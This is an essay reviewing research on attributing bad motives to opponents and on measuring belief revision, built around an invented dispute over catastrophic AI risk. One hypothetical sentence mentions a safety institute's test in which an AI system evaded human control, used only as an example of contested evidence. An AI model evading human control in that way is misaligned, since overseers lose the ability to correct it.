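# Imputing Bad Motives to Opponents and the Willingness to Revise Beliefs About Contested Risks

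## The question and how belief revision is measured

Imputing a bad motive to an opponent means explaining their view by ill will, personal gain or group loyalty, and setting aside the evidence they offer for it. People do this in many heated disputes, and it can be studied in the dispute over catastrophic risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to extinction. People who explain their opponents this way may become harder to persuade. Alternatively, their distrust may be a sensible response to a source with something to gain. Or the imputation may simply result from the disagreement and have little effect on what anyone later believes.

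Imputing bad motives can take several forms, as this invented exchange shows. Ruth works at an AI safety institute and tells Colin, who runs a software company, that she puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 20 percent. Colin puts it at 5 percent and says that her institute would lose its donors if it found the risk to be small. Ruth says that his company's share price depends on nobody worrying. Colin says that her whole circle settled on the answer years ago and drops anyone who doubts it. Ruth says that people in his position know how dangerous these systems are and lie about it.

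The remarks about donors and share prices are self-interest attributions, which explain a view by the money, status or power its holder stands to gain from it. Colin's remark about Ruth's circle is an ideological attribution, which explains a view by loyalty to a creed or group. Colin accepts that Ruth means what she says and denies only that evidence led her to her view. Ruth's last remark is a malicious attribution, which explains a view by an intent to deceive, as hers does, or to harm.

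Colin could instead have said that Ruth has never trained a large model and does not understand how one works, which is a charge of incompetence. Yip and Schweitzer (2015) connect trust with perceptions of a person's ability, benevolence and integrity, and a charge of incompetence concerns only ability. A malicious attribution questions benevolence or integrity, which even a very able person may lack. The charges also predict different mistakes, since an incompetent forecaster may err in either direction, while one who has been bought will err in the direction that suits the funders. Ruth can answer a charge of incompetence by explaining how a large model works, but that explanation will not answer the charge that donors pay her to worry. People often make both charges together, especially under naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is, so that those who disagree must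 be uninformed, irrational or biased.

A label of this kind may affect the person who applies it, the person who receives it, and anyone listening. The claim that imputing motives blocks revision is mainly about the person who applies it. The question is whether Ruth, having decided that Colin lies, gives less weight to what he or anyone on his side says next. Colin may also hold his view more firmly after hearing the accusation, but that is a separate effect. Kennedy and Schweitzer (2018), in *Building trust by tearing others down*, found that accusing someone of unethical behaviour lowers trust in the accused. It also raises trust in the accuser, provided observers think the accuser wants to defend moral norms and has no ulterior motive. A bystander may therefore trust Ruth more and Colin less without having learned anything about AI. That may help explain why people make accusations in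 public, but it is not evidence that Ruth's own 20 percent estimate has become harder to change.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Updating means changing the probability one gives a claim after receiving evidence or argument. If Ruth hears a good argument from Colin and goes from 20 percent to 12, she has updated. Closed-mindedness is unwillingness to read or listen to the other side's material, and researchers can measure it by offering people articles and counting how many they open. Willingness to negotiate is readiness to bargain, for example over a rule that makes AI companies report accidents. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for dislike and distrust of the opposing group, as distinct from disagreement with its views.

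A result on one of these does not carry over to the others. Ruth may read everything Colin publishes, looking for mistakes, and stay at 20 percent. She may refuse to read him and still drop to 10 percent because a colleague she trusts shows her the same result. To bargain with Colin, she has to believe he will keep his side of a deal, but she can believe that and still think he is wrong about everything. She can also loathe him and still notice when he has a point. So an experiment that finds more dislike, or fewer articles opened, cannot show that people revise their beliefs less unless it also measures belief revision.

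Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, measured closed-mindedness and updating in the same people and found that the two diverged. They studied intellectual humility (acknowledging the limits of one's own knowledge and appreciating what others contribute), so the experiment provides no direct evidence about motives. They recruited 495 Americans who gave at least some credence to the claim that common childhood vaccines can be unsafe, and for a second study 389 who gave some credence to the claim that the 2020 presidential election was rigged against Donald Trump. Participants filled in humility questionnaires and rated the belief from 0 to 100. They then saw five links to short texts against it, with the option of moving on, and rated the belief again.

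People who scored one point higher on the seven-point humility scale opened about 30 percent more links in the vaccine study and 28 percent more in the election study. But humility did not directly predict how far their beliefs then moved (p = .305 for vaccines, p = .068 for the election). There was a small indirect association, since people who opened more links revised their beliefs slightly more. In the vaccine study, it amounted to less than a tenth of a point on the 100-point scale for each point of humility. If the researchers had counted only links, readers could have concluded that humility changes people's beliefs.

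Two months later, 198 of the election participants answered again, and by then the humbler ones *had* revised their beliefs more (p = .003), although the links they had opened did not explain the difference. Gollwitzer and colleagues speculate that these participants may have paid closer attention to the news in the meantime. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that a rating taken five minutes after the evidence is not conclusive evidence of whether someone can change their mind.

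People's judgements of evidence are also easily mistaken for belief revision. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one suggesting that it does and one that it does not. Some of the students supported capital punishment and others opposed it. Both groups found the study that favoured their own side more convincing. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge new evidence as stronger when it favours what one already believes. Participants also reported that their beliefs had shifted to match. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found substantial biased assimilation, which correlated with reported attitude change.

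Researchers have often cited the 1979 experiment as proof that mixed evidence drives opponents further apart. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) tested that reading and concluded that real polarization occurs but is infrequent. Belief change is hard to measure partly because people's own reports of it are weak evidence that it happened. Someone who has just called a study convincing may feel obliged to say that it convinced them.

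People can also criticize evidence and still revise their beliefs in response to it. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) describe a 1987 experiment in which the psychologist Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical of the research than other participants were, but they also substantially raised their estimate of their own chance of getting the disease. Anyone who had asked them only about the quality of the research would have wrongly concluded that they were unwilling to revise their beliefs.

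### Scoring a change of mind

The simplest measure of belief revision is how far a person's rating of a claim moves in the direction the evidence supports. People rate the claim from 0 to 100, see the evidence, and rate it again. This measure is easy to use and understand, but it doesn't show how far a person should have moved. A five-point change could reflect stubbornness if the evidence was strong, or gullibility if it was weak.

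Bayes' rule supplies the missing standard. In its odds form it reads:

odds after = odds before × Pr(S | true) / Pr(S | false)

S is the new evidence, or signal. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the signal if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, designed an experiment in which every term in Bayes' rule was known. He asked 990 Americans how likely various political statements were to be true, and paid bonuses that made honest answers the most profitable. A computer then told them "true" or "false" four times, and they knew that each signal had a three in four chance of being right. The likelihood ratio was therefore 3 for a "true" signal and 1/3 for a "false" one. One true statement was that median household income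 fell by more than 4 percent between 2009 and 2012. Participants initially gave it a 57.8 percent chance of being true on average, or odds of about 1.37. Three "true" signals and one "false" one multiply those odds by 9, to about 12.3, or a probability of 92.5 percent, but the participants reached only 73.5 percent.

That gain of almost 16 points is less than half of what Bayes' rule requires, although it looks like open-mindedness when measured by subtraction. Across all the political statements, Hill estimated that a signal moved people 73 percent as far as Bayes' rule required, measured in log-odds, where the rule becomes addition. Signals that agreed with a person's starting belief moved them 106 percent as far as required, which is statistically indistinguishable from 100 percent, and opposing signals moved them 59 percent as far. People therefore favoured their own side, but Democrats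 and Republicans both moved toward the truth on every statement.

The method worked because everyone knew how reliable the computer was. Ruth and Colin have no agreed measure of each other's reliability. Suppose her institute publishes a test in which an AI system evaded human control. If Colin thinks this report is three times as likely if the risk is real than if it isn't, he should raise his probability that the risk is real from 5 percent to about 14. If he thinks the institute would have published the same report either way, because its donors expect it, his likelihood ratio is 1 and he should stay at 5. A researcher who sees him stay at 5 cannot tell whether he ignored the evidence or weighed it correctly given what he believes about the source. Hill points out that unless researchers measure or assume how people read the signal, any pattern of learning can be made to fit Bayes' rule.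 *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs* (Bullock, 2007) argues that this flexibility makes the rule inadequate as a standard of rationality.

Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two ideally rational agents can move further apart after learning the same evidence, so growing disagreement does not by itself show that either side revised its beliefs irrationally.

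Where possible, researchers can address this problem by asking participants how informative they think the signals are. Tappin and colleagues adapted Hill's design, using signals that were right two times in three, and asked this question in their second study. Earlier experiments, which mostly had people judge the quality of new information, suggested that the most analytical partisans were also the most biased. Comparing final beliefs with the Bayesian benchmark instead gave little sign of this, and more analytical people ended up closer to the benchmark.

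### The measure that rival researchers accepted

Psychologists who study political ideology have argued for decades about who resists evidence. Some hold that conservatives are more rigid, others that left and right are about equally rigid, and others that people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. In 2022 members of all these camps ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree beforehand on the methods and on which results would support each side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes the technique as a way for rivals to break deadlocked debates by designing tests of their competing predictions together.

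*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) began with a list of 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity. The collaborators, who held rival views, removed every measure that any of them thought was flawed, mixed up with ideology itself, or not a measure of rigidity at all. Only "evidence-based belief updating" remained, so they defined rigidity as less of this updating and scored it by subtraction.

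A pretest on about 2,000 people produced matched pairs of statements, such as the claims that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the two main studies, a total of 6,181 participants rated one statement from each pair, read a short report of university research supporting it, and rated it again. On every topic, more than half moved toward the evidence and between 11 and 25 percent moved away from it. Liberals moved 20.4 points on average and conservatives 17.7 in the first study, compared with 14.7 and 12.8 in the second. With both studies combined, a one-standard-deviation increase in political extremity was associated with 1.0 to 1.5 points less updating, on a scale from −100 to 100. The corresponding reduction for self-described conservatism was 0.6 to 1.0 points, and conservative attitudes on specific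 issues showed no reliable relation to updating.

The rivals agreed on these numbers and agreed that the effects were too small to be of much practical use. Bowes told Dolan (2025), in *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?*, that the effects were smaller than she would have presumed. The team had deliberately not decided in advance how large an effect would have to be to count, and Bowes and colleagues concede that those who think conservatives are more rigid and those who think both sides are equally rigid can both read the results as support. They also acknowledge that someone who already agrees with a statement has little room to raise their rating, and that someone who disagrees may raise it because the experimenter so plainly expects it. They did not check whether the new ratings lasted.

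The choice of sources matters more than any of this for the question of motives. The team kept only sources that liberals and conservatives trusted to a similar degree, which was right for their purpose because it kept distrust of a source from being mistaken for rigidity. But if imputing bad motives makes people harder to persuade, it presumably does so largely by making them distrust the source, and a design that removes this distrust would miss the effect.

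## The case that imputing bad motives blocks revision

The argument that imputing motives makes people harder to persuade begins with naive realism. Ruth, from the invented exchange, believes that her 20 percent comes straight from the evidence, so she expects any reasonable person with the same evidence to estimate about 20 percent too. When Colin says 5, she assumes that he has missed something and sends him the papers. He reads them and still says 5. He is no longer uninformed, and Ruth doesn't doubt her own reading, so she concludes that something other than the evidence is keeping him at 5, with his share price the obvious candidate.

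Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, describes the same steps, drawing on a 1996 chapter by the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward. In her example, someone who supports a welfare bill learns that a colleague opposes it despite having heard the same facts, and decides that ideology or self-interest has distorted the colleague's judgement. People can reach this conclusion without starting out hostile. According to You Are Not So Smart's *Why you often believe people who see the world differently are wrong* (2015), Ross and Ward concluded that naive realists go into political arguments confident that open-minded discussion will soon narrow the disagreement, and look for something wrong with the other side when it doesn't.

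Ruth might hesitate if she thought her own judgement was just as open to distortion, but Pronin's research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others and miss it in oneself, suggests she will not think so. College students who read descriptions of various biases, including self-interest and biased assimilation, rated themselves less prone to each one than the average American and than their classmates. Travellers at an international airport rated themselves less prone than the other people there that day. Doctors think gifts from drug companies sway other doctors but not themselves.

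Pronin attributes much of this to the way people check for bias. They look inward, and because bias mostly works outside awareness, they find none and conclude they are unbiased, but they judge others by their behaviour. Explaining the problem doesn't always help. In *I AM Being Fair*, Frantz (2006) induced participants to favour someone they liked, then explained the bias and asked them to correct for it, but they failed to. Pronin reports that teaching people how little introspection reveals can remove the blind spot, though she leaves open whether they then try to correct their judgements.

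### From suspicion to dismissed evidence

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a suspicion of this kind could limit revision. Suppose Colin sends Ruth an argument that the risk is small. She thinks an honest Colin would have a 60 percent chance of finding such an argument if the risk is small and a 20 percent chance if the risk is real. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so if she believes he is honest, her estimate of the chance that the risk is real should fall from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

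Now suppose Ruth thinks there is an even chance that Colin is a hired advocate, who would send an argument like this whether the risk is real or small. Her chance of receiving it is then 60 percent if the risk is real and 80 percent if it is small. The likelihood ratio is 3/4, so her estimate falls only to about 16 percent. Her suspicion has removed about two-thirds of the argument's effect.

The argument also makes Ruth more suspicious. A hired advocate would certainly have sent it, but an honest man might not have, so she should raise her estimate of the chance that Colin is hired from 50 percent to about 66 percent. His next argument will therefore move her less than this one did.

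Ruth's arithmetic is correct, and if she had good evidence about Colin's finances, this might be the right way to treat him. People who hold that imputing motives blocks revision object that her 50 percent came from the disagreement itself. They say she used her own opinion about AI to judge Colin's honesty, then used his supposed dishonesty to protect that opinion.

Some findings Pronin reviews support this account. American students who disagreed with the president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than did students who supported it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, students saw more bias in another student the further that student's views on possible responses to terrorism were from their own. People also overestimate the influence of self-interest. College students assumed that an offer of payment would affect their peers' plans to give blood, but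 it made no difference to their own.

People in a dispute can be wrong about what the other side thinks, as well as why they think it. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) asked partisans in the abortion debate how they understood the issue and how they thought their opponents understood it. They repeated the exercise with a racially charged incident at Howard Beach in New York. The two sides did differ in many ways, but overestimating a difference was far more common. If Ruth does this, she will think Colin's position is stranger than it is, and so more in need of a discreditable explanation.

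None of this establishes the last step, in which Ruth gives Colin's evidence less weight. Pronin's sequence goes from disagreement to perceived bias to conflict. Separate evidence is needed that people also discount what a supposedly biased opponent shows them, though this is a natural inference and the arithmetic shows how large the effect could be.

### How suspicion escalates a dispute

Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, ran experiments on how disagreement leads to conflict. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes the first set, in which participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied how moderate or extreme her position was, but this made no significant difference. An extreme position would be one sign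 of bias, so the result counts against the idea that people detect bias from signs of it in the speaker. Participants seem to have judged the president's bias by how far her view was from their own.

The next experiment tested how people respond to an opponent they think is biased. Participants imagined dealing with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. Some read a psychological profile describing the senator as prone to biased judgement, and others read one describing the senator as objective. They then indicated their preferences among cooperative options, such as listening attentively and trying to understand each point, and competitive ones, such as attacking the senator's credibility. Nearly everyone preferred cooperation, but those who had read that the senator was biased preferred it less strongly.

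Kennedy and Pronin then studied how people respond to an opponent's tactics. Participants thought an opponent who used competitive tactics was more biased and less reasonable than one who cooperated. When facing competitive tactics, they were also less hopeful of settling the disagreement and more inclined to respond aggressively. Attacking an opponent who seems biased therefore makes the attacker seem biased too, and gives the opponent a reason to attack back. Kennedy and Pronin call this a bias-perception conflict spiral.

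The senator experiment is good evidence that believing an opponent is biased makes people more combative, because the researchers decided which profile each participant saw. Pronin describes a similar result from an experiment on terrorism, in which people led to see suicide terrorists as biased favoured bombing and ground strikes, while people led to see them as objective favoured negotiation. In both experiments, though, the researchers supplied the belief about bias. A participant who has a psychologist's report on the senator has better grounds for suspicion than Ruth has, and may reasonably act on it.

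Kennedy and Pronin did not measure belief in any disputed claim. The closest outcome was willingness to listen attentively, which is a measure of closed-mindedness, and participants only predicted their own behaviour. *Biased About Biases* suggests that people stop reasoning with a biased opponent because they expect facts to have no effect on him. That would explain why Ruth gives up on persuading Colin, but not why Colin can't persuade Ruth.

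This kind of hostility can still lead indirectly to a fixed belief. Pronin told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the spiral makes it difficult even to sit down and talk. If Ruth and Colin stop talking, she will no longer hear arguments from him that might change her mind. How much this matters depends on how persuasive she would have found them. In the vaccine study by Gollwitzer and colleagues, the people who read more of the opposing material revised their beliefs only slightly more than the rest.

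### Love on one side, hatred on the other

A biased opponent may be sincere. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) studied an imputation closer to malice in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*. They proposed that people in a conflict think their own side fights out of love for its members and the other side out of hatred for its enemies. They called this the motive attribution asymmetry and ran five studies of it.

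In the first study, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of either their own party or the opposing one. They rated how much the party was motivated by love (empathy, compassion and kindness toward its own members) and by hate (dislike, indifference and hatred toward the other party). In the second and third studies, representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza answered simpler questions about why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. In the fourth, another 498 Israelis answered questions about Palestinian motives only. The participants in the fifth were again American partisans.

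| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 285 Americans (scale 1–7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Study 2: 497 Israelis (scale 1–4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Study 3: 1,266 Palestinians (scale 1–4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Study 4: 498 Israelis (scale 1–4) | – | – | 2.52 | 3.29 |
| Study 5: 331 Americans (scale 1–7), no payment offered | 4.66 (all 331) | 4.09 (all 331) | 3.89 | 5.27 |
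| Study 5: payment offered | | | 4.70 | 4.35 |

Every group that rated both sides said its own side was motivated more by love than by hate, though the Palestinians rated their own side's two motives almost equally. Every group that wasn't offered payment said the other side was motivated more by hate than by love. When the Israelis in the second study had to choose one motive for each side, 72 percent chose love as their own side's motive and 90 percent chose hatred as the Palestinians' motive. Among Palestinians, 58 percent chose love as their own side's motive and 83 percent chose hatred as the Israelis' motive.

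The fourth study also found that Israelis who attributed more hate than love to Palestinians were less willing to negotiate (r = −0.23) and less likely to say they would vote for a two-state deal (r = −0.15). They were also more likely to think Palestinians could not change their basic character (r = 0.27). These correlations are modest, and the attribution score accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in willingness to negotiate.

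In a further analysis in the supporting information, Israelis who attributed more hatred to Palestinians were less willing to negotiate (r = −0.32), but those who attributed more love to them were also slightly less willing (r = −0.11). If failing to see the other side's love made people less willing to negotiate, the second correlation should have been positive.

Correlations cannot show which came first, so the fifth study matters most. All 331 participants rated their own party's motives and then the opposing party's. Before rating the opposing party, half of them learned that the most accurate participant would win $12. As the table shows, this offer reversed the pattern, and these participants attributed more love than hate to their opponents. They were also more optimistic that the parties could settle their disputes, at 3.52 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.14 for the others,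 a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. They were less inclined, by the same margin, to think that their opponents could not change.

The payment had no significant effect on willingness to negotiate (p = .30) or on the belief that a settlement could benefit both parties (p = .17). The other two outcomes did change, with p-values of about .03, but neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes. Across the whole sample, the attribution score was almost unrelated to willingness to negotiate (r = −0.05).

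The reversal is also hard to interpret because Waytz and colleagues scored accuracy by comparing each participant's answers with what members of the opposing party had reported about their own motives. A Democrat who is sure that Republicans hate her party but would never admit it has the best chance of winning the prize if she attributes love to them. The prize would then have changed her guess about how Republicans answer questionnaires without changing her opinion of them. Participants may also have taken the prize as a hint that the obvious answer was wrong. The unpaid group knew about the comparison too, so the money must have made the difference, but it could have done so by making people think harder about their opponents or guess more shrewdly. The small rise in optimism is the best evidence that some paid participants thought differently about their opponents.

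Waytz and colleagues write that the asymmetry increases unwillingness to negotiate, but their evidence for this is a correlation among Israelis, and their American experiment found no significant effect on that outcome. Later researchers have repeated the causal claim. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, for example, cites the work for the claim that the asymmetry drives intergroup conflict.

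Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, state that nobody had yet replicated the asymmetry. They ran two studies of Democrats and Republicans using nearly the same questions, the first with 635 people and the second with a follow-up after three months. People who felt more threatened by the other party rated its motives more negatively, but their ratings of their own party did not vary with threat. Neither study tested an offer of payment, so the only evidence for the reversal is still one experiment with one $12 prize.

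These studies also differ from the dispute between Ruth and Colin because Waytz and colleagues asked why people fight or support fighting, not why they believe what they believe. An Israeli could think that hatred motivates the rocket attacks and still take a Palestinian's account of some disputed event seriously.

### The objectivity illusion in the 2016 election

Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020) come closest to showing the full sequence. In *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election*, they followed voters through the American presidential debates to examine whether the objectivity illusion predicts how people's views later change. This illusion is the belief that one's own side reasons from evidence while the other side reasons from bias. The researchers define the error as thinking one's own side exempt from bias, and do not claim that partisans are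 always wrong about their opponents.

On the day of the first debate, 870 people rated how far seven influences had shaped the views of average Trump supporters and average Clinton supporters. Three influences were good (careful consideration, knowledge of facts and history, and concern for what is best for the country) and four were bad (biased media coverage, misinformation, propaganda and self-interest). The researchers subtracted the average rating of the bad influences from that of the good ones, once for each participant's allies and once for their adversaries. Allies scored +1.24 and adversaries −3.00. The gap between a participant's two scores measured the illusion for that person. It was about equally large among supporters of the two candidates, except that very strong Trump supporters showed a somewhat larger gap than very strong Clinton supporters.

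The researchers questioned 696 of these people the day after the first debate and 509 the day after the last one. In the results, "high" and "low" mean illusion scores one standard deviation above and below the average. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

Among people high in the illusion, 91 percent thought their candidate had won the debates, compared with 64 percent of those low in it. Over the 24 days, the high group's support strengthened by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale and the low group's weakened by 0.11 points, although the second change was not quite significant. Only 1.1 percent of the high group left their candidate or became undecided, compared with 15.4 percent of the low group. Participants could also choose a book to receive if they won a lottery, and 15.9 percent of the high group chose one that favoured the opposing candidate, compared with 40.2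 percent of the low group. People higher in the illusion also expected to be more upset if a child of theirs married a supporter of the other party (r = 0.33).

Committed partisans might think badly of their opponents and also stay loyal without either causing the other. Schwalbe and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for how strongly people had supported their candidate at the start and how they rated the two sides' personal traits, such as honesty and warmth. All the relationships remained significant. The link with firmer support grew stronger, perhaps because people who began at the top of the scale had no room to rise.

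The researchers ran a second study two days before the election. About 1,700 new participants read a blog post by a fictitious author who supported either Trump or Clinton. Undecided voters thought the two versions were about equally objective, but partisans thought the author was far more objective when he shared their preference. As in the first study, people who showed more of this illusion became firmer in their support after reading the post (r = 0.15), and this held with similar controls.

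Among Clinton supporters, 13.4 percent rated the average Trump supporter very or extremely evil, and 17.5 percent of Trump supporters said the same of the average Clinton supporter. Similar shares (16.2 and 15.0 percent, respectively) thought it very or extremely likely that the other side's supporters would commit deadly terrorism. People with a stronger illusion were more likely to call their opponents evil (r = 0.20). That link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how participants rated the blogger's traits, which suggests the link may reflect general dislike.

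Schwalbe and colleagues say that their data are correlational and do not permit causal claims. They suggest a cycle in which the illusion leads people to judge the debates in their own side's favour. That judgement strengthens their support, which makes them surer of their own objectivity. Their statistical model fits this cycle, but it also fits a parallel one that starts from partisanship.

Their control for partisanship is also coarse. Participants could say they leaned toward a candidate, supported one strongly, or supported one very strongly. Two people who both answered "strongly" might differ a good deal in commitment, and the more committed one would probably think worse of the other side and be less likely to switch. The ratings of opponents may partly reflect commitment that the three answers missed, in which case the harsh view of opponents would result from the disagreement.

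The measure is also limited because only two of its seven influences, self-interest and concern for the country, are motives. Misinformation, propaganda and biased media coverage are ways of being misled, which can happen to people with good intentions. On both sides, self-interest produced the smallest gap between ratings of opponents and ratings of one's own side. Clinton supporters rated the influence of misinformation at 5.97 for Trump supporters and 3.56 for their own side, while their ratings for self-interest were 5.61 and 4.39. The typical partisan in this study sees opponents as misled more than as self-interested. The results are therefore better evidence about naive realism in general than about the imputation of bad motives.

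### Beliefs about facts

These researchers measured very few beliefs about facts. The outcome closest to a change of mind was candidate support, which depends on values as well as beliefs. A voter can decide her candidate is wrong about the economy and still support him for the judges he would appoint. Her opinion of who won a debate is closer to a factual judgement, but there is no agreed way to settle who won.

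Waytz and colleagues did ask one question with a factual answer, at least in principle. In their fourth study, Israelis predicted how Palestinians would respond to a freeze on settlement building, and those who attributed more hatred to Palestinians tended to expect a worse response (r = −0.26). But this prediction is about the opponents themselves, so one would expect it to be related to opinions of their motives. The researchers also did not give participants evidence about the likely response and then ask them to predict it again.

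Ruth's 20 percent estimate is about AI systems, and Colin's motives have no bearing on whether those systems are dangerous. To test whether her opinion of him stops her from revising it, a researcher would have to change what she thinks of his motives, keep his argument the same, and record her estimate before and after she reads it. Kennedy and Pronin changed what people thought of the senator's motives while keeping his argument the same, but they then asked people how they would treat him rather than measuring whether their beliefs changed.

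## The case that distrust of suspect motives is reasonable

Colin's motives affect how much Ruth can learn from his claim that AI systems are safe. Nobody can check everything, so people rely on what others tell them, and what a speaker stands to gain is some evidence of how reliable they are. A buyer can discount a car dealer's praise of a car for this reason without being closed-minded.

The tobacco industry is the standard case in which suspicion was right. In 1954 the heads of the major tobacco firms created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, whose stated goal was to investigate how smoking affects health. In fact it produced propaganda, partly by picking out and sharing misleading results to manipulate what people believed. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) retells this history from *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The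 committee's audience had little else to distinguish it from an ordinary research body, so who funded it was one of their best clues. A smoker who said "they only say that because they sell cigarettes" was attributing the claims to self-interest, and he was right. He would also have had more accurate beliefs about smoking than a neighbour who trusted every source equally.

### How much a suspect assertion is worth

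Suppose a smoker in the 1950s thinks there is a 0.2 probability that cigarettes are harmless (H), and a source tells her that H is true. An honest source looks at the evidence and asserts H with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Otherwise it denies H. A self-interested source asserts H regardless of the evidence.

If she knows that the source is honest, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Her odds go from 1/4 to 1, and her probability from 0.2 to 0.5. If she thinks the source is equally likely to be honest or self-interested, she has to average over the two types:

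Pr(assertion | H true) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

Pr(assertion | H false) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6

The likelihood ratio is now only 1.5, and her probability rises to 0.27. The assertion also tells her something about the source:

Pr(self-interested | assertion) = 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.76

Her husband hears the same assertion and starts with the same opinion of the source, but he gives a probability of 0.8 that cigarettes are harmless. For him the last calculation is 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6), so his suspicion rises only to 0.60. The table shows where both of them stand after one assertion and after a second, which an honest source would base on a fresh look at the evidence.

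| | Wife (starts at 0.2) | Husband (starts at 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in H after one assertion, source known to be honest | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Belief in H after one assertion, source equally likely to be either type | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Suspicion of that source after one assertion | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Belief in H after two assertions, source known to be honest | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Belief in H after two assertions, source equally likely to be either type | 0.28 | 0.86 |
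| Suspicion of that source after two assertions | 0.86 | 0.66 |

The couple disagreed only about cigarettes, and neither made a mistake, yet the wife now has a much lower opinion of the source. Disagreement alone can therefore make a rational listener suspicious. In the experiment by Kennedy and Pronin, the more participants disagreed with a university president, the more biased they thought she was. People who reasoned perfectly would also show this pattern to some degree, so it need not be a sign of prejudice.

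This partly answers the objection that Ruth uses her opinion about AI to judge Colin's honesty and then uses his supposed dishonesty to protect her opinion. Under Bayes' rule she can do both in a single step, but she can't discount the same assertion twice. If the wife raised her suspicion to 0.76 because of the first assertion, and then judged that assertion again using her new suspicion, she would end at 0.23 instead of 0.27. People may well do this without noticing. The initial suspicion of 0.5 also needs some support from outside the dispute, such as knowing who pays the source. Otherwise the disagreement counts twice, once in setting the suspicion and again in raising it.

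Suspicion weakens the effect of an assertion but does not reverse it, so the wife still moves toward what the source told her. Repetition won't move her much further, though. A third assertion brings her back to 0.27 and a tenth leaves her at 0.22, because an honest source would probably have reported the opposite by then. A single admission that cigarettes were harmful would persuade both her and her husband, because a self-interested source never says so and they would therefore know this one was honest. The husband would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, exactly as far as if he had trusted the source from the start. Someone who imputes self-interest to an opponent therefore has good reason to listen for statements that go against that interest.

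### Testimony and argument

All of this applies to testimony, where the listener has only the speaker's word. The speaker's motives matter much less if he offers an argument the listener can follow or data she can check, and they have no bearing on whether a proof in geometry is valid.

C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the practice of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he says so only because he is a man. Lewis objected that one has to show *that* someone is wrong before explaining *why* he is wrong. If a man claims to have a large bank balance, anyone who suspects wishful thinking should first check his accounts. His wishes are relevant only if the sums are wrong,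 in which case they may help explain the mistake.

When Ruth discounted the argument Colin sent her, she treated it as testimony, because she considered only how likely he was to send it. If she can follow the argument and see that it is sound, she should accept it whoever sent it, and setting it aside because of his shares would be Bulverism.

The tobacco case shows why Lewis's rule does not make motives irrelevant. The committee shared its results selectively, so a reader could have checked a study, found nothing wrong with it, and still have been misled because the committee had withheld less convenient ones. A speaker's motives are a reason to look for what he has left out, since an argument can be correct in everything it states and still omit the most important consideration. Many listeners also lack the training to check a technical argument, so they can only treat it as testimony.

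### Hanlon's razor

Listeners still have to decide how suspicious to be at the start. Hanlon's razor is a popular rule for this: never attribute to malice what stupidity can adequately explain. In *Hanlon's Razor* (2021), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne and the psychologist Peter Ditto examine whether this is good advice. They interpret "malice" broadly, to include self-interest, pride and prejudice as well as ill will. "Stupidity" includes bad reasoning, but also a lack of information and the bad luck of reasoning well from misleading evidence. They think the rule is relevant only where both explanations are plausible.

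One defence of the razor is that it makes people more accurate, because they see bad motives too often. Ballantyne and Ditto cite a 2005 study by Reeder and colleagues, who found that people attributed self-interest and other negative motives to their opponents, especially if they were strongly involved in the issue. They also cite a 2020 study by Walmsley and O'Madagain, who found that when people know someone has both a good and a bad motive, they tend to assume the bad one is the main reason for acting.

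Ballantyne and Ditto accept this evidence but doubt that it is enough to support Hanlon's razor. People could see malice too often even if malice were common. In many disputes one side is right, so neither malice nor stupidity is needed to explain its view. Some errors come from both, as when Richard Nixon ordered his men to break into the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist. Ballantyne and Ditto also know of no research that tests whether thinking about the razor improves people's judgement.

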